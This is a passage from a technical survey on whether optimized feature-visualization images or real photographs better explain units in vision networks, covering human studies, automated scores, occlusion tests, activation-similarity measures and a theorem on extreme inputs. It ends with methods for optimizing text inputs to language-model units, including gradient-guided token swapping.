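GoogLeNet was a favorable choice for optimized images, since Olah and colleagues had developed their method on it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine image classifiers, including GoogLeNet, a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the more recent ConvNeXt, and two vision transformers. The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen units, recruited more than 1900 crowdworkers, and analyzed 76,000 answers that passed their quality checks.

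With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did worse with optimized images for all seven networks for which the researchers made them. The researchers made none for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so. The newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and people's accuracy with photographs did not depend on how well a network classified images.

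Poorly chosen settings could put optimized images at a disadvantage in networks other than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore set the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit, looking for the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They also ran the optimization for at least 2500 steps and stopped it based on the size of the gradient, not after a fixed number. But they changed only these settings, so the result applies to the 2017 method and not to every way of making an optimized image.

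Optimization produces much more recognizable pictures for adversarially trained networks. With optimized images, people predicted the responses of units in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than those of units in the normal ResNet-50. Photographs were still much more helpful, so noise in the optimized images can explain only part of the gap between the two methods.

Participants' confident answers were correct more often than their unconfident ones for almost every network when they used photographs, but for at most two networks when they used optimized images. Someone who relies on optimized images may therefore find it hard to judge which of their interpretations to trust.

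### Do natural queries favor natural references?

The reference photographs and the strongly activating query come from the top of the same sorted dataset, so they are likely to share colors, backgrounds and subjects, including some that don't affect the unit. A participant could match them without knowing which shared properties matter.

Extreme queries are very bad at separating a correct explanation from a wrong one that is correlated with it. Suppose again, as in the earlier example of stripes and baseballs, that a unit responds only to stripes, and that b, the strength of everything else that makes up a baseball, has a correlation of 0.8 with them. One query photograph activates the unit three standard deviations above its mean and the other three below. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects b will look for the photograph with the higher b. On average b is 2.4 in the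 first photograph and −2.4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each, so this participant will almost never choose wrong. If the queries instead come from the 60th and 40th percentiles of activation, the same participant is right only 68% of the time. A participant who understands that the unit detects stripes is right every time in both versions.

Borowski and colleagues gave two replies to the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage. They argued first that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so the queries should be natural. They also argued that, according to supporters of optimized images, these images should show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they aren't limited to the dataset. If so, people should be able to use that knowledge on photographs too. These are good reasons to use photographs as queries, but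 they don't justify using only the most extreme ones, which Borowski and colleagues chose to make the task easy.

Matching the two kinds of reference more closely is difficult. The optimized images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization once an image activated a channel as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had low contrast and hardly any recognizable features, so using them would probably have made the optimized condition worse.

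### A program that does the same task

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that only compares images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that its developers tuned to agree with human judgments. For each query, the program calculates the average similarity to the high-activation references and subtracts the average similarity to the low-activation ones. If this difference is Δ₊ for the strongly activating query and Δ₋ for the other, the probability that the program chooses correctly is

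p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))).

The constant α controls how sharply p changes with the difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋, and the researchers fitted it to human results for 5% of the units. Suppose the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high-activation references and 0.3 to the low-activation ones, so Δ₊ is 0.3. If the other query's average similarities are 0.4 and 0.5, Δ₋ is −0.1. Δ₊ − Δ₋ is then 0.4, so the program assigns the correct answer the higher probability. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

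With photographs as references, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across individual units. Random variation in the human results would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. For the average accuracy of whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, and randomly chosen units fell in between.

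The program does not model what a unit detects, yet its success predicts human success almost as well as the noise allows. People may therefore rely largely on visual resemblance when the references are photographs. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a unit whose top photographs all look alike should also be easier to understand. But the program's success does show that a person could do well on the task without understanding the unit, which strengthens the objection to comparing optimized images with photographs in this way.

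An automatic score makes much larger surveys possible. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied theirs to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that units tended to be less interpretable in networks that classified images more accurately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other measures computed from a unit's example images, such as how clear their common theme is and whether they have several distinct meanings. User studies tested how well three of these measures agree with human perception. Both approaches start from real examples, so their main results can't show whether optimized images or real examples explain a unit better.

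### Ruling out the wrong answer

A participant can also succeed by working out what a unit does not respond to. If all the low-activation references show corn and one query does too, the other query must be the right answer, whatever the unit detects. Several participants in the original experiment told Borowski and colleagues that they had used the low-activation images this way.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well this strategy works. They repeated the task for two of the networks from the 2023 study, but replaced the high-activation references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These images contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who needed that information should have been right half the time. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and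 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

The baselines also affect comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, the order reverses, with a gain of about 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the points available above the baseline, which were 40 for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. The result is about 57% for both, so by that measure the networks are equally easy to interpret. The control shows that the original difference was unreliable, but it doesn't clearly show that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

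Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs over optimized images. In the second laboratory experiment, participants were also more accurate with photographs (73%) than with optimized images (65%) when they saw only one high-activation image and no low-activation ones. Elimination could still have widened the gap in the other conditions. The gap was 19 points when participants saw nine high-activation and nine low-activation images, but the larger number of high-activation images may also have contributed.

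To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't ask participants to choose between two answers. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. A click scores 50 if the activation there equals the image's average and 100 if it lands on the strongest point. In the other, participants describe the feature in their own words. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers, and they analyzed responses from 377 participants. In the clicking task, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images, to 86 for ViT-B/16, trained on labeled images.

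Participants in both tasks saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of the active regions together, so we can't tell from the results which of these helped. The results also show that a feeling of understanding can be misleading. People were most confident when they described features of DINOv2, although it had the lowest score in the clicking task and the least agreement between people's descriptions. This is also a reason for caution about the ratings of visual clarity discussed earlier.

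### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimized images is that they show what causes a unit to activate. Comments on the first study led Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues to test this claim with an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of uniform color hiding part of it. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

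Since both copies come from the same photograph, general resemblance to the references helps participants much less. For a channel that responds to dogs' heads, a participant has to know that the head matters more than the grass. If optimized images isolate the causes of an activation, they should be particularly helpful in this test.

The study involved 323 crowdworkers. Its main analysis covered 18 randomly selected channels and five groups of 50 people. One group saw nine photographs and another saw nine optimized images. A third saw five photographs and four optimized images, because researchers often look at both together. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that most affected the channel. The fifth saw no references.

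| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% or 68% |
| Photographs, mixed references or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |

The paper gives 68% for optimized images in its abstract and 67% in its results. People did significantly better with each of the four kinds of reference than with none, but the four did not differ significantly from one another. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not give people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives do. Photographs also lost the advantage they had in the original task, as one would expect if part of that advantage had come from matching whole photographs.

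However, the test could easily have missed a real advantage of a few points, because references of any kind added only about seven points and the margins of error were three to five points. The two lead authors also did the task and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

Simple rules that ignored the references did nearly as well as people who saw them. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the one whose square covered the more uniform area. People who saw no references probably used similar rules, which would explain why they did better than chance.

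The squares were also large, each 90 pixels wide on a 224-by-224 image, or 16% of the picture. A square that hides the stitching on a baseball will usually hide most of the ball as well. The test can show whether people know roughly where the important part is, but not whether they can separate a feature from the object that carries it. Supporters of optimized images claim this separation as the images' strength. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

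The blurred photographs point to the same limitation. They showed participants which part of each reference mattered but didn't improve their answers. Either people could not apply this to a new photograph, or the two squares often differed too little in their effect on the unit. The second explanation has some support, because accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies.

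### MACO and the 2017 method

A better way of making optimized images could change the result. Fel and colleagues used a similar covering task to compare MACO with the 2017 method, and analyzed responses from 174 participants in four groups. One group saw images from the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the transparency map, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no references. No group saw photographs, so the study can't show whether MACO does better than they do.

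Each participant answered 57 questions, one for each combination of 19 classes and three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In a pilot study with one square in its original position, even people without references were right 83% of the time, because that square often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved it in the main study to cover another object or a different part of the same object.

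Fel and colleagues report the results as differences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the transparency map and 0.92 without it, compared with no references, and by 0.43 and 0.66, respectively, compared with the 2017 method. All four differences were significant. The 2017 method did not differ significantly from no references, and the transparency map made no significant difference.

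If people were right, for example, 60% of the time without references, their odds of being right would be 1.5. An increase of 0.69 in the log-odds would double the odds to about 3, or 75% correct, and an increase of 0.92 would give about 79%. The reported differences imply that the 2017 method raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would give 66%. This is close to the improvement from 60% to 67% that Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues found significant with the same method. The two studies therefore agree better than their significance tests suggest, and the later one is not evidence that the 2017 images have no effect.

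MACO's improvement is substantial, but it was measured only on output classes, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "computer mouse", which are an easier kind of unit. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the MACO image only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is less hidden, so the task tests whether the image makes the class recognizable. A unit in the middle of a network may respond to something without a familiar name, and recognizing an object in its image could lead a participant to the wrong answer.

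Newer experiments have not settled how photographs compare with the best optimized images. The covering test by Görgün and colleagues, described earlier, included inner units but compared only different kinds of optimized image. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses a matching task with photographs alone. Participants see a group of 24 images from one end of a channel's range and decide which of two other groups, one from each end, matches it. Because participants see groups, their choice depends less on the peculiarities of a single query image. The same design could compare photographs with optimized images.

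### Weaker activations

Most of these experiments use the photographs with the most extreme activations, although a unit's response to ordinary photographs may matter just as much to how the network works. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested what happens when the queries are less extreme, using two versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained on images with captions. They kept the references the same but took the queries from the 99th, then the 95th, then the 85th percentile of activation.

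Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. Accuracy with optimized images was close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test optimized images at the 95th percentile, because accuracy with them had been fairly low even with the most extreme queries. The 99th percentile is still a high activation, exceeded by only about 12,800 photographs in a dataset of 1.28 million. Both kinds of reference thus seem to explain a unit's behavior only in a narrow range near the top, which is narrower for optimized images. Units that were easy to predict with extreme queries did not necessarily remain easy with weaker ones.

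A critic could call this test unfair because weaker activations may have different causes from the ones visible in the references. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that the activations they examined form a single smooth peak, with no separate group of very high values. But different causes can produce a single peak. The unit in the earlier example responds to cats and somewhat less to cars. The two groups overlap so much that their combined distribution has only one peak, yet the top nine photographs usually contain no cars. If the queries are cars, the references help participants little. The low accuracy would then correctly show that the top images explain the unit incompletely, and adding more images like them would not fill the gap.

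The references always came from the extremes of activation, so the results also don't rule out that photographs can help people understand weaker responses. Showing photographs from the whole range of activations, in order, might help people predict moderate activations much better, but these experiments did not test this.

### Unusual inputs and unexpected behavior

Every query in these experiments was an ImageNet photograph, sometimes with a square on it. If an optimized image showed a pattern that strongly activates a unit but rarely occurs in photographs, it would not help participants answer any of the questions. It could even distract them from what usually activates the unit. A network in use may receive drawings, damaged images or deliberate attacks, and testing how well people predict its response to these would require including them as queries. The tests with planted triggers described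 earlier come closer to this, but they did not include a comparison with top photographs.

Participants in these tasks also only compare two images that the experimenters selected, whereas a researcher studying an unfamiliar unit has to come up with a hypothesis and think of an image that could disprove it. The optimized images of branches without a bird, for example, were useful because they suggested editing the bird out of a photograph. The forced-choice task doesn't measure whether images prompt such ideas. Borowski and colleagues likewise note that their task measures only one use of an explanation, and they suggest testing whether photographs and optimized images work better together. The mixed references in the covering test showed no sign of a benefit from combining them, but that test was also poor at distinguishing the two methods on their own.

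## Does the network process optimized images as it processes real ones?

An optimized image and a photograph can both activate a unit strongly while activating very different neurons in earlier layers. A researcher could then learn little from the optimized image about how the network arrives at its response to photographs. This could be one reason people predict responses to photographs less accurately from optimized images than from real examples. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this difference in earlier-layer activity in GoogLeNet.

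### Comparing activations layer by layer

The study used units in the last layer because each has a known target, its class. Photographs of one class share features, such as wings in airplanes or paws in cats, so they should activate some of the same neurons in earlier layers. A good optimized image for that class should activate those neurons too.

To compare two images, they took all the activations in a layer for each image and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. With n activations and no ties, it is

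ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a neuron's ranks for the two images. Here is an invented layer of four neurons:

| Neuron responds to | Photograph A | Photograph B | Optimized image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 9 | 30 | 80 |
| Sky | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Wheels | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Fur | 1 | 2 | 60 |

The rankings for the two photographs differ only in the order of sky and wheels, so their correlation is 0.8. The correlation between photograph A and the optimized image is 0.2. The unusually high activations of optimized images cannot lower the correlation by themselves, because multiplying every activation by ten would leave the ranks unchanged.

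Geirhos and colleagues then placed the result on a scale with two baselines. The average correlation between photographs of the same class counts as 1, and the average between photographs of different classes counts as 0:

similarity = (r_optimized − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

If the same-class average is 0.5, the different-class average is 0.3, and optimized images have an average correlation of 0.32 with photographs of their class, the similarity is 0.1.

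Comparing every pair of ImageNet validation photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1800 years. The researchers therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each with the 2017 method, and compared only a fraction of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, similarity stayed near 0. In those layers, an optimized image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza or airplanes were. Similarity rose in the last third, although Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations there could have arisen in different ways. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result.

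An ordinary change of dataset can't explain why optimized images produce unusual activations. The researchers checked this by computing new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10% to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. However, optimized images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is, so their unfamiliarity could still explain the result.

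### What low similarity implies about the unit

An optimized image does activate its unit, but it can do so through different earlier neurons than photographs do. Suppose a unit adds up ten inputs with equal weights. Photographs of its class activate the first five at 2 each, for a total of 10, and the optimized image activates the other five at 10 each, for a total of 50. The image correctly shows five inputs that raise the unit's activation, but not the five that usually raise it in photographs.

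Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how networks process natural images. That would be true of this unit, although the unit is still sensitive to what the picture shows. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* draws a similar distinction about an optimized image that raised a model's predicted response in the face area to four times that for a photograph. The image strongly activates whatever the model uses to predict that response, but this doesn't mean that the model processes it as a face.

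The measure can also be low for reasons that have little to do with how the network reaches its answer, because it includes every neuron in a layer, even those that don't affect the unit. Most photographs of airplanes contain sky, which supporters of optimization want optimized images to leave out. An optimized image without sky will differ from those photographs even if the network detects the wings in the same way.

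The measure also treats each position separately. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for every combination of channel and position, so an image that repeats a wing everywhere will differ from a photograph with two wings even if both activate the same channels. The same-class baseline accounts for objects appearing in different places in different photographs, but not for a pattern that fills the whole image.

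An optimized image with a similarity of 0 may still contain some features of its class. Photographs of different classes share smooth shading, backgrounds and other general properties, which raise the baseline, and an optimized image may lack these. A more direct test would compare only the neurons that contribute to the unit's activation, for instance with the relevance scores that VITAL uses. The published result is strong evidence that the network's overall response to optimized images differs from its response to photographs, and weaker evidence that different neurons contribute to the unit's activation.

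Even if the network processes an optimized image much as it processes real ones, the image may not be a good explanation of the unit. Suppose every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the same neurons as the photographs but would still mislead the viewer about what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give this example and describe their test as necessary but not sufficient.

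### Optimized images that activate more natural neurons

Some optimized images avoid this failure. *Feature Accentuation* repeats the comparison using Pearson correlation, which measures how close two sets of activations are to a linear relationship. Conventional optimized images again correlated poorly with real photographs. But photographs altered by the paper's own method were more similar to real photographs of the class than the real ones were to each other.

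An optimized image can resemble photographs of a class more closely than they resemble each other, because it can be more typical than any real example. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and an unrelated individual part, with equal variance. The activations of two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while those of an image containing only the shared part have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each photograph's. This higher correlation doesn't make the image more natural than a photograph.

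The method penalizes changes to early activations, which directly produces some of the similarity in early layers, so the later layers are the better test. A moderate penalty worked best. A very strong penalty kept early activations close to those of photographs but gave worse results in later layers, and with no penalty the images drifted toward conventional optimized ones. The images' activations did not always stay close to those of the starting photograph and could instead resemble those of other photographs of the class. This is a drawback if the aim is to explain the network's response to that one photograph.

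In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found more agreement between the two kinds of image by measuring how units in the same layer respond to each other's strongest inputs. Suppose that photographs chosen for the "Siberian husky" unit activate it at 10 and the "Alaskan malamute" unit at 8, while photographs chosen for the malamute unit activate the two units at 8 and 10. The pairs (10, 8) and (8, 10) point in nearly the same direction, about 13 degrees apart. If neither unit responded to the other's images, the angle would be 90 degrees.

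In a real network, the pairs for the husky and malamute units were almost parallel, while those for the husky and aircraft carrier units were perpendicular. When Bykov and colleagues used optimized images instead of photographs, the angles were typically about the same. They worked mainly with late layers, where Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes optimized and real images more similarly. Optimized images can thus preserve the relationships between late units even if neurons in earlier layers respond differently to them than to real images.

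Blending the two kinds of image is another way to test whether a network processes them differently. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a white canvas and makes sparse changes until an embedding model, which turns images into lists of numbers, represents the canvas much like a chosen photograph. Similarity to the photograph generally rises as these changes appear. But when the experimenters gradually blend the finished image into the photograph, similarity often drops sharply, then recovers as the photograph becomes dominant. This suggests that the sparse image is not a faint version of the photograph. The drop doesn't show which internal neurons respond differently, and it could partly be because blending destroys a fragile pattern before the photograph becomes clear.

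### Units that never activate on photographs

A unit's optimized image depends on its incoming connections. The unit's role in the network also depends on how often real inputs activate it and on its outgoing connections.

Silent units, which never activate on ImageNet, are an extreme case. They make up between 2.28% and 4.36% of the units in three ResNet classifiers, yet the optimized images of silent channels look ordinary. Someone who saw only these images would have no reason to suspect that the channels contribute nothing when the network classifies ImageNet photographs.

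The white-noise calculation from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit computes

f(x) = max(0, w·x − 6),

where w has length 1. Among 1.28 million noise images, the highest value of w·x is about 5, so the unit's activation is 0 for all of them. The best image of the same length gives w·x = 388 and an activation of 382. That image is the filter w, exactly as it would be for a unit without the threshold. The search does have to follow w·x − 6 before the negative values become zero, because the gradient of f is zero wherever the unit is silent.

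If a unit's activation is zero on every image in the dataset, deleting the unit would not change the network's output for any of those images, because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight and the product is always zero. Dataset search shows this immediately, since even the highest activation in the sorted list is zero.

A unit can be inactive on one dataset and active on another, so the choice of dataset matters. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in a CLIP network that responds to *Star Wars*. Its optimized image shows this, but its top ImageNet photographs do not, because ImageNet has no images related to the films. A unit that is inactive on its network's own training images is a different case, because the network learned its task from those images. Its optimized image could still matter if the network later receives unusual inputs that activate the unit.

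Neither optimized images nor dataset examples show what happens after a unit activates. Two units with identical incoming weights have the same optimized image and the same top photographs, but one may raise the score for "dog" and the other lower it, depending on their outgoing weights. To find a unit's effect, a researcher has to trace its outgoing weights or change the unit and observe the result. Hilton and colleagues took the second approach when they removed the buzzsaw direction from the CoinRun network.

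### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images are misleading but its accuracy barely changes. They prove that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is not enough to guarantee good predictions about that unit.

They define understanding as the ability to predict a unit's activation f(x) for a new input x. Every input value and every activation lies between 0 and 1. They assume the search works perfectly, so the researcher knows the input x_max with the highest activation, the input x_min with the lowest, and both activations, f_max and f_min. A decoder is any rule, such as a formula or a person's judgment, that turns this information into a prediction for every possible input.

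A decoder can always guess the midpoint between f_max and f_min, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that for many kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every function f of such a kind, there is a function f′ of the same kind with the same highest and lowest points, for which the decoder's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min)/2.

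The proof rests on pairs of functions like these:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

One can think of x as the share of the most activating image in a blend with the least activating one.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher can't tell whether the activation there is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Each function also reaches one of its extremes at more than one point because part of it is flat, but giving the flat parts a slight slope would remove these ties and barely change the argument.

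The next table lists what a researcher might know about f in advance and whether that knowledge guarantees each kind of prediction.

| Known about f | Exact value | Value within a chosen error | Nearer maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network with the lowest possible average loss on some data | No | No | No |
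| It changes at a rate of at most L | No | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never lies above a straight line between two of its points | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
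| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the result is slightly weaker, because the proof guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half.

A constant function has the same value everywhere, and any two points determine a straight-line function of one input. A limit L on the rate of change can also narrow the possibilities. If f rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, it must rise in a straight line when L is 1, but both f₁ and f₂ are possible when L is 2. In general, an input at distance r from x_max has an activation of at least f_max − Lr, so images very close to an optimized image must activate the unit almost as strongly. Photographs are usually far from optimized images, so this guarantee is of little use for them unless L is very small. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes, so the theory fits the finding that people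 predict a unit's responses more accurately from optimized images when the network has had such training.

The images that maximize and minimize a weighted sum of several inputs may not determine its response to other images, even though the best image for a first-layer neuron is its filter. For a two-pixel image, f = x₁ and f = 1 − x₂ both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. When each pixel has its own limits, every pixel with a nonzero weight is at one end of its range in the best image, which shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

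If the search instead limits the length of the whole image to ρ, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image is ρw/‖w‖. The difference between the highest and lowest activations is then 2ρ‖w‖, and their midpoint is the constant. The image, the difference and the midpoint together determine the function completely. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularization could make weighted sums predictable. A constraint can therefore make an optimized image more informative as well as more readable, although no such result is known for deep units.

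### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a misleading function exists for every decoder, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their examples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how likely such functions are, because that would require knowing what kinds of networks result from training on realistic data.

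In the row about trained networks, a function qualifies if it minimizes the average loss on some set of data, and the proof uses different data for f₁ and f₂. A researcher who knows that a network was trained on ImageNet has information that this row doesn't take into account. That information might rule out many of the misleading functions, but nobody has shown that it does.

The theorem also measures a decoder by its largest error on any possible input, so a decoder that predicted every photograph correctly could still fail because of one noise image. Considering only photographs would not restore the guarantee, because a large enough network can keep the same highest and lowest points while producing almost any activations between those two values on a finite set of photographs.

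The same reasoning applies to the top real examples. Nine photographs and their activations determine the function only at those nine inputs. Geirhos and colleagues expect highly activating photographs to pass their similarity test, but acknowledge that one could still construct a network whose top photographs are misleading. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on extreme inputs of either kind, and gives no reason to prefer photographs.

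Dataset search can avoid the problem because it computes the unit's activation for every photograph, not just the top nine. A researcher can form a hypothesis from the extremes and then test it on a random sample. If the hypothesis correctly predicts whether the activation is high or low for 950 of 1000 new random photographs, its error rate on similar photographs is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%, whatever function the unit computes. Optimization alone can't test a hypothesis this way, because it doesn't sample the inputs that the network normally receives.

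### Why people can still predict better than chance

Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem is consistent with experiments in which people shown optimized images choose the more activating of two photographs more often than chance. The experiments mostly used photographs with extreme activations, which are easier to tell apart than random ones. Under the theorem, a person's way of interpreting pictures can also work for some functions, but for each of these there is another function with the same extremes for which it fails.

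But that second function may never occur in a trained network. People did better than chance on average over hundreds of randomly chosen units, which suggests that training tends to produce units that people can interpret, at least at the extremes. Their accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation. This fits the theorem's main lesson that the ends of a function's range reveal little about the rest.

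Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different activations in earlier layers might explain why photographs helped people more than optimized images did. This is plausible but untested. They measured similarity for output classes, while most of the human experiments used units inside the network.

The theory predicts that simpler functions should be easier to understand from optimized images. For a weighted sum, the gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so a gradient that hardly turns during optimization is one sign of a simple function. Geirhos and colleagues measured this for 84 units in GoogLeNet for which they had human scores. They started from each of a unit's 20 most activating photographs, ran 512 optimization steps, and recorded the angle between the gradients at successive steps.

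Units whose gradients turned less at the very start of the search tended to have higher human scores. The rank correlation between angle and score was −0.36, so the ranking by angle accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking by score. Including later steps weakened the relationship. The researchers tried many numbers of steps, so the strongest correlation may overstate the effect.

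A second measure, how far the intermediate images lie from a straight line between the starting photograph and the finished image, had a correlation of only 0.02 with human scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary. They suggest training networks to have more linear units and testing whether people find them easier to interpret, which would show more directly whether linearity is the cause.

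## Can inputs be optimized for units that read text?

Researchers can optimize text for a unit in a language model, but they need a different kind of search than they use for images. Activation maximization changes an image by small amounts, which isn't possible with text. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can turn gradually from green to red, while nothing sensible lies between the words "green" and "red".

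A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes everything else from those numbers. A researcher can use gradients to adjust the embeddings step by step and raise a unit's activation, but the optimized embeddings usually don't match any token. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a small network that reads image captions. The average cosine similarity between an optimized embedding and the nearest real one was only 0.24, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the researchers replaced each optimized embedding with the nearest real word, the resulting text activated the units less strongly than the best text from the captions.

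### Mixing tokens, then settling on one

One workaround is to optimize the choice of token. Each position in the text gets a weight for every token in the vocabulary, with the weights at each position summing to 1, and the network receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. The weights can change smoothly, but the best mixture may be 60% one token and 40% another, which no real text can produce.

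Poerner and colleagues therefore used a method called Gumbel-softmax, which gradually forces a choice. If p is the list of weights at one position, the network receives a mixture with the weights

p′ = softmax((log p + g) / τ).

Here g is random noise, which makes the search try different words, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at a temperature of 1 but become 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. By the end of the search, almost all the weight at each position is on one word.

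The resulting five-word sequences activated units more than the best sequences in the captions did, and some revealed responses that the caption sequences had not. For the output "race", the best caption fragment was about horse racing, while the optimized text mixed words for horses and motorbikes. In the part of the network that predicts what a scene looks like, optimized text rarely contained function words such as "a" or "in", which suggests that these words have little effect on it. The captions could not show this, because ordinary sentences are full of such words.

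The method worked much less well on BERT, a larger language model that Google released in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, but the activation often ended up lower than at the start. In one case "hands" was the best word for a position, but it had a low weight early on, and the falling temperature eliminated it. In another, "for" activated the neuron strongly but words with similar embeddings did not, so the search had no gradient to follow toward it. A single neuron seems to give the search too little guidance. The mixtures themselves were not the main problem, because the same procedure worked comparatively well at recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer.

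### Testing the swaps that a gradient suggests

The more successful approach keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to decide which changes to try. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacks on language models, represents each token as a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient for this list contains a slope for every token, including those not in the text. Replacing token a with token b should change the activation by roughly the slope for b minus the slope for a. Each round has four steps:

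1. Compute the slopes at every position in the text.
2. Shortlist the tokens with the best slopes at each position, typically a few hundred.
3. Make a batch of copies of the text, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
4. Run every copy through the model and keep the one with the highest activation.

The last step is necessary because the slope is only reliable for small changes to the embedding, and swapping a token is a large change. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, and the unit computes 4e − e². If the current token has e = 0, the slope is 4. For tokens with e = 1, 2 and 5, the predicted activations are 4, 8 and 20, but the true values are 3, 4 and −5, so the token with the highest predicted activation has the lowest true one.

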